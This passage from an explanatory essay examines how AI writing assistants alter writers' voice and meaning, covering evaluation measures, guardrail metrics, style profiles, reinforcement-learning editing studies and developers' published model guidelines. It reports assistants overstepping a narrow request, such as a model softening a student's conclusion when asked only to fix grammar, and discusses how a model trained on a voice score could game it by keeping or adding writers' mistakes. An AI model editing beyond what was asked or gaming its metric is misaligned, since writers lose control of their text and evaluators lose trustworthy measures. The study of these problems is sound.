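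These cases suggest that losing a writing habit doesn't always harm the writer, but they don't justify unlimited rewriting. A request to fix the spelling in a complaint to a landlord doesn't include making the complaint calmer, nor does a request for natural English include changing the writer's opinions.

### Where logs and writers' accounts disagree

In Hwang and colleagues' study, interviews and logs gave different pictures of the same writing sessions. Most writers preferred the personalised tool. They felt it helped preserve their voice and its suggestions needed less adjustment. But the logs showed no significant difference between the two tools in how often writers requested suggestions or what share they accepted.

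The writers may have been responding partly to the label "personalised", since the researchers told them which tool was personalised before discussing its effects. Thirty avid readers rated passages by six of the writers without knowing which tool had produced them, and saw no difference in how well the two versions preserved the author's voice.

But the logs don't show that the writers were wrong either. With only 19 people, the results are compatible with a difference in acceptance rate of more than ten percentage points in either direction. Also, the writers' main claim was about how much they had to revise, which neither the request rate nor the acceptance rate measures. Their experience may have been like the example of assistants A and B, where people accept output from both equally often but have to revise more with one than with the other.

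Usage logs cover many people and don't depend on memory, but they don't record writers' reasons or the changes writers make after copying the text into another program. If the people who like an assistant least turn it off, they also drop out of the logs, and the acceptance rate among the remaining users may rise while the number of satisfied writers stays the same.

Writers can give their reasons in interviews and surveys, but they may not notice every change to their prose, as the study of vows and apology letters suggested. They may also describe how carefully they would like to edit rather than how hurriedly they accepted a suggestion.

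Both kinds of evidence mislead when researchers average over people with different goals. In Hwang and colleagues' logs, a romance writer accepted 67 percent of suggestions from the personalised tool, which imitated the writer, and 41 percent from the other tool. A writer on spiritual subjects accepted 71 percent from the personalised tool and 20 percent from the other. Because the average difference was close to zero, other writers must have accepted a smaller share of the personalised tool's suggestions than of the other tool's.

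## How designers test for the gap and try to close it

Logs, interviews, ratings and text comparisons each miss something, so a company choosing between two editing models needs to use several of them on the same drafts.

### Six measures of two editing models

In this invented example, a company has two models that edit emails and personal letters. The heavy editor rephrases freely, and the light editor leaves most wording alone. Two hundred writers each supply a draft and some older texts, and ask both models to fix the mistakes in the draft. The company then collects evidence in five ways.

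- Copy-editors mark the errors in each draft beforehand, so staff can count how many each model fixes and how many sentences it changes for other reasons.
- Checkers compare the claims in each edited text with those in the draft, because a similarity score can miss a reversal.
- An attribution program learns each writer's habits from the older texts, then tries to identify the writer before and after editing.
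- The writers see both edits without labels and rate how much each one sounds like them.
- Readers who know neither the writers nor the models rate the quality of the edited texts.

All scores are out of 100, and higher is better. The authorship score is the program's accuracy on the edited texts as a percentage of its accuracy on the drafts.

| Measure | Heavy editor | Light editor |
|---|---|---|
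| Errors fixed | 96 | 86 |
| Sentences with no unrequested change | 40 | 90 |
| Texts with every claim intact | 92 | 98 |
| Authorship signal kept | 30 | 85 |
| Writers' rating for "sounds like me" | 55 | 80 |
| Blind readers' rating for quality | 84 | 74 |

If the company looks only at errors fixed and readers' ratings, the heavy editor averages 90 and the light editor 80. Across all six measures, the light editor leads by 85.5 to 66.2.

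The winner depends on how much weight the company gives to voice. Averaging the authorship signal and the writers' ratings gives the heavy editor 42.5 for voice and the light editor 82.5. If voice has a weight *w* and the two surface measures share the rest, the heavy editor scores 90 − 47.5*w* and the light editor scores 80 + 2.5*w*. They tie when *w* is 0.2, so the company will release the heavy editor if voice has less than a fifth of the weight and the light editor if it has more. More data can't show which weight is right, because a writer may reasonably want a low one for a cover letter and a high one for a letter to a friend.

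An average can also hide a group of unhappy writers. The light editor would get its average of 80 for "sounds like me" if 160 writers rated it 90 and the other 40 rated it 40. If those 40 all wrote in a dialect that the model kept correcting, the company would notice only if it looked at their ratings separately.

### Guardrails and averages

In a weighted average, a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. Suppose an engineer modifies the light editor, and readers' ratings rise from 74 to 86 while the share of texts with every claim intact falls from 98 to 90 percent. The average of the six measures still rises, from 85.5 to 86.2. A company that relied on the average would release the new version, even though it alters claims in 16 more of the 200 texts.

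Companies that run A/B tests often use guardrail metrics to prevent this. These are measures that must not get worse while the team tries to improve something else. For example, an online shop testing a new page to increase sales might reject any version that loads much more slowly. If the editing company allowed the share of intact texts to fall by at most one point, it would reject the new version however much readers liked it.

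Guardrails are best suited to harms that improvements elsewhere can't make up for. If an edit puts the wrong dose of a medicine in someone's message, smoother emails for other people don't help that person. Voice is harder to protect this way, because many writers willingly give up some of it, and a fixed minimum would be too strict for some writers and too lax for others.

Showing that something has not got worse also takes a lot of data. If 196 of 200 texts keep every claim, the model's true rate could plausibly be from about 95 to 99 percent. To rule out a one-point fall by the usual statistical standards, the company would need roughly 2,400 texts for each version, or fewer if both versions edited the same drafts. A test on 200 texts that finds "no significant fall" is therefore weak evidence that the rate has not fallen. Adding guardrails also causes more false alarms. If a harmless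 version has a 5 percent chance of failing each of six independent guardrails, it has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least one.

### How a voice score can be gamed

Malik and Awan suggest that developers could optimise an assistant to preserve authorship signals while it improves the writing. If the measure of those signals becomes a training target, one easy way for the assistant to score well is to leave in the mistakes that help identify a writer. With enough training, it might even add the writer's usual mistakes to sentences they had spelled correctly.

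The company can reduce this problem by comparing the assistant with a careful copy-editor who fixes only errors. Suppose an attribution program identifies the writers of 80 percent of the original drafts, 74 percent after the copy-editor corrects them, and 50 percent after the assistant edits them instead. Of the 30 points lost, 6 come from corrections the writers asked for and 24 come from the assistant's additional changes. A score well above 74 percent for the assistant would be suspicious, because it would probably mean that the assistant had left errors in place or exaggerated the writers' habits.

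*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes conflicting results on how easily language models can fool authorship verification programs, which judge whether the same person wrote two texts. In one study, by Zeng and Nini, OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to imitate particular people under several kinds of prompt, but its texts failed to fool established verification systems. Another study used more strategic attacks with open models, and its best attack succeeded at impersonation 78 percent of the time. Training an assistant to raise a verification score is more like the strategic attacks than like simple prompting, so a company that does this should test the result with a verification program that wasn't used in the training.

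Writers' ratings are harder to game, but they can still be gamed. People may rate an edit more highly just because it is labelled as being in their own style, so a test should hide the labels.

### Style profiles from a writer's own samples

A style profile is a short description of how somebody writes, included in an assistant's instructions. *Who Owns the Text?* tested profiles with 176 people, who each wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. The assistant offered at most one sentence at a time, and only when the writer asked.

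Half the participants, chosen at random, first submitted a sample of their writing. GPT-4o summarised each sample as five characteristics, such as tone, formality and sentence structure, and the assistant used the summary to make suggestions.

On a seven-point scale, people's sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. The type of document may explain some of this gap, because nobody wrote a proposal or a cover letter without AI. The evidence for the profiles is stronger because they were assigned at random. Profiles raised ownership by 0.43 points, about half the size of those drops. They had almost no effect on the effort people reported or the quality of the text.

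The assistant's words also made up about 5 percentage points more of the final text for people with profiles. A company that treated a high share of AI text as a sign of lost ownership would have been wrong here.

The study's four questions covered ownership, responsibility, and personal and emotional connection to the text, but not whether the text sounded like the writer. The researchers also didn't use attribution software or a style embedding to compare the finished texts with the samples. They based their claim of a better stylistic fit on examples, some of which are unconvincing. For instance, "I thrive in dynamic environments where innovation meets impact", suggested with a profile, sounds no more individual than "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset", suggested without one.

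Submitting a sample may itself have made people feel more involved, or led them to expect suggestions in their own style. The professional writers Hwang and colleagues interviewed preferred a tool they knew was personalised, although readers who didn't know which tool had been used saw no difference in voice. To separate the effect of submitting a sample from the effect of personalisation, researchers could ask everyone for a sample but have the assistant use the samples from only half of them.

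*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested voice more directly. It gave language models a few samples of an everyday author's writing and a summary of what a new text should contain, then asked them to write the text in that author's style. It judged the results with authorship attribution, authorship verification, measures of style and an AI detector, and found that the models still struggled to imitate ordinary people's writing. Newer models may do better, but together the two studies suggest that a profile can make writers feel that a text is more their own without making it sound much more like them.

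### Training a model to edit as people do

A developer can also change the editing model itself. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth aimed to make hostile, overemotional or unclear arguments more suitable for discussion, using edits like those a person would make.

People tend to make self-contained changes that a writer can accept or reject one at a time, but language models often scatter small changes that depend on one another. For example, a model might change "me and my sister had been fixing up the boat" to "my sister and I had been fixing up the boat" through two separate suggestions, one deleting "me and" and the other adding "and I". If the writer accepted only the deletion, the sentence would mean that her sister had been fixing up the boat alone.

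Ziegenbein and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to suggest edits that pass three checks:

- Similarity: the edited sentence's embedding is close enough to the original's.
- Fluency: the edit doesn't make the grammar worse.
- Pattern: the sequence of kept, deleted, added and replaced words resembles the sequences in human edits to Wikipedia, Wikinews and research papers.

The reward for a set of edits *E* to an argument *a* is

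$$R(a,E) = \alpha\, r_{\text{arg}}(a,E) + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{edit}}(E,a)$$

Here $r_{\text{edit}}$ is the share of edits that pass all three checks, and $r_{\text{arg}}$ is a classifier's appropriateness score for the argument after a program applies only those edits. The reward is a weighted average of the two, with α setting the weights. If four of five edits pass, the resulting argument scores 0.6, and α is 0.5, the reward is 0.7. The failed edit adds nothing to the reward, even if applying it would have raised the appropriateness score to 0.9.

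The researchers also trained versions with only one of the checks, or with none, while still rewarding appropriateness. The table shows the percentage of edits that passed each check on 225 test arguments.

| Checks used in training | Similarity | Fluency | Pattern | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no extra training | 82 | 66 | 93 | 54 |
| None (appropriateness only) | 66 | 49 | 90 | 32 |
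| Similarity | 95 | 37 | 97 | 35 |
| Fluency | 61 | 87 | 76 | 39 |
| Pattern | 73 | 45 | 98 | 28 |
| All three | 92 | 76 | 94 | 67 |

This is unusually direct evidence that training a model on one measure can make it worse on another. The model trained for similarity became much less fluent, and the one trained for fluency drifted further from the writer's meaning. Each version trained on a single check also passed all three checks less often than the original model.

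The model trained with all three checks made only 42 percent of the arguments acceptable to the classifier, compared with 90 percent for the model trained for appropriateness alone. GPT-5, a stronger general model, did well when prompted for the same task without special training. It made 62 percent of the arguments acceptable, and 62 percent of its edits passed all three checks.

Human raters saw less improvement than the automatic checks measured. On a five-point scale, they gave the fully trained model's edits 4.46 for being human-like and the original model's 4.42. Only the difference in fluency, 4.46 compared with 4.38, was statistically significant. Some of the gain on the automatic checks may therefore come from the model learning to satisfy those particular checks.

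Ziegenbein and colleagues then ran the model on its own output until the share of acceptable arguments stopped rising. This took 11 rounds and raised the share by 24 points. Individual edits stayed nearly as close to the sentences they changed as before, but the changes added up, and a similarity score between the whole argument and the original fell from 0.74 to about 0.50. The researchers conclude that repeated editing pushes arguments towards generic appropriateness and away from what their writers meant. Yet three raters who compared four versions of 100 arguments for overall quality ranked the eleventh-round version first 82 percent of the time.

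A company that relied on those raters would choose the eleventh-round version, even though it had drifted much further from the writers' arguments than the first-round version. A guardrail can catch this drift only if it compares the finished text with the writer's first draft, rather than with the version from the previous round.

The study did not test whether edits preserved the writer's voice. The checks reward edits that resemble other people's editing, much of it on an encyclopedia, and the raters had not written the arguments they judged. The similarity check is also lenient, accepting any edit that scores above about 0.68. The harmful rewordings in Frias's study all scored at least 0.83 on the embeddings used there.

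### Fine-tuning on one author's work

Fine-tuning a model on a single author's books has produced the most convincing imitations. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, experts and ordinary readers compared human and AI passages written in the style of acclaimed authors, judging them on faithfulness to the author's style and on quality. After fine-tuning, the share of experts who chose the human version fell by 53 percentage points for style and 45 points for quality. Among ordinary readers, it fell by 33 points for style and 13 for quality.

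Readers can judge style and quality differently. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared passages that AI models and trained writers wrote in the style of particular authors. When the models worked from instructions and a few examples, college-educated general readers were about equally likely to choose either version as truer to the author's style (odds ratio 1.06), but they tended to prefer the AI version for quality (odds ratio 1.82). A test of preference alone would have suggested that the AI was better at the author's voice, although readers judged the two about equal.

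This remedy has therefore been tested on voice, but the judges were readers, not the authors themselves. The models also wrote new passages instead of editing drafts. A model that can write a convincing page in a novelist's style may still replace a sentence she chose carefully when it edits her draft.

Most people also haven't written several books for a model to learn from. A user's emails might provide enough text, but many would be replies about work, in a style that may not suit a letter to her sister. *Who Owns the Text?* recommends treating even a short style profile as sensitive data, with explicit consent and a way to delete it. A model trained on years of private messages would need at least as much protection.

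### Separate controls for proofreading and rewriting

Designers can offer separate commands for correcting errors and for rewriting, so that the assistant doesn't have to guess how much to change. If the writer of the draft about the boat chose proofreading, the assistant would make the four corrections and perhaps ask about "me and my sister" in a comment. It would make the prose smoother only if she chose rewriting.

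Malik and Awan's experiments support this separation, since grammar-only prompts removed far less of the writer's voice, at least as software detects it, than heavy rewriting did. However, the researchers chose the prompts, so the results don't show which command writers would use. Many of the UK writers preferred AI paragraphs that misrepresented them, so some writers might press "rewrite" every time because the result looks more impressive.

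When a writer asks for a narrow change, the assistant also has to limit its edits to that change. Abdulhai and colleagues found that a model asked to correct a student's grammar could soften the essay's conclusion. An assistant could check its edits before showing them, and offer any that don't fix an error as separate suggestions.

*Who Owns the Text?* proposes a "hold my voice" setting, which would follow the writer's profile closely, and a looser one for exploring alternatives. It also proposes a button that would rephrase a suggestion in the writer's style while keeping its idea. The researchers did not build or test these controls, and they would depend on a profile that captures the writer's voice.

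### What developers tell their models about editing

Many assistants run on general models, so the instructions that developers write for those models also affect editing. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution that describes the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have, and it uses the document in training.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Somebody who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so "making substantive edits to content" would interpret the request too liberally. Similarly, if Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one a user asked about, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. An editor following the same principle, if asked to correct the spelling in a letter, would mention a doubtful date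 without changing it.

The essay example protects content more clearly than voice, because an edit could keep every claim and still replace the writer's voice. But the constitution also asks Claude to respect preferences users don't state and might not think to mention. Askell and Carlsmith illustrate this with a programmer who wouldn't want Claude to switch programming languages. A writer's wish to keep her own phrasing seems like the same kind of preference, although the constitution doesn't use that example.

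OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026 around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision retired much of the detailed style guidance and added a section on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

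That context could help an assistant learn that a writer likes sentence fragments, but it could also mislead the assistant if most of it is her formal work email. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the new guidance, models should adjust to context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request.

Mowshowitz also quotes a passage that warns against models that follow instructions only literally or optimise for "immediate approval", which is roughly what an acceptance rate measures. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In one of its examples, a person might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its prediction as the person's decision. By that standard, an assistant asked to correct the spelling in an angry complaint could suggest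 a calmer tone, but it should not quietly remove the anger.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude's outputs might not always match the document's ideals. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect its revised Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that OpenAI had begun testing how well its models followed the principles in an earlier version of the Spec.

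No published test seems to measure whether either company's models keep their edits within the scope of a request. The nearest evidence for Claude is *Voice Under Revision*, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 two months after Anthropic published the constitution. Claude heavily changed the style of personal stories, but the prompts asked it to improve or rewrite whole stories, a much broader request than improving an essay's flow. GPT-5 mini does seem to have gone beyond a grammar request when it changed the student's conclusion, but that experiment took place before OpenAI revised the Spec.

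Researchers could test for the gap directly by giving a model the same drafts with three requests: fix the spelling, improve the flow, and rewrite the text for a particular reader. They could then count the changes that went beyond each request. If the first two requests produced nearly the same text, the model would be handling them as the same request. Researchers could also plant a wrong date in each draft to see whether the model points it out, changes it without telling the writer, or misses it.
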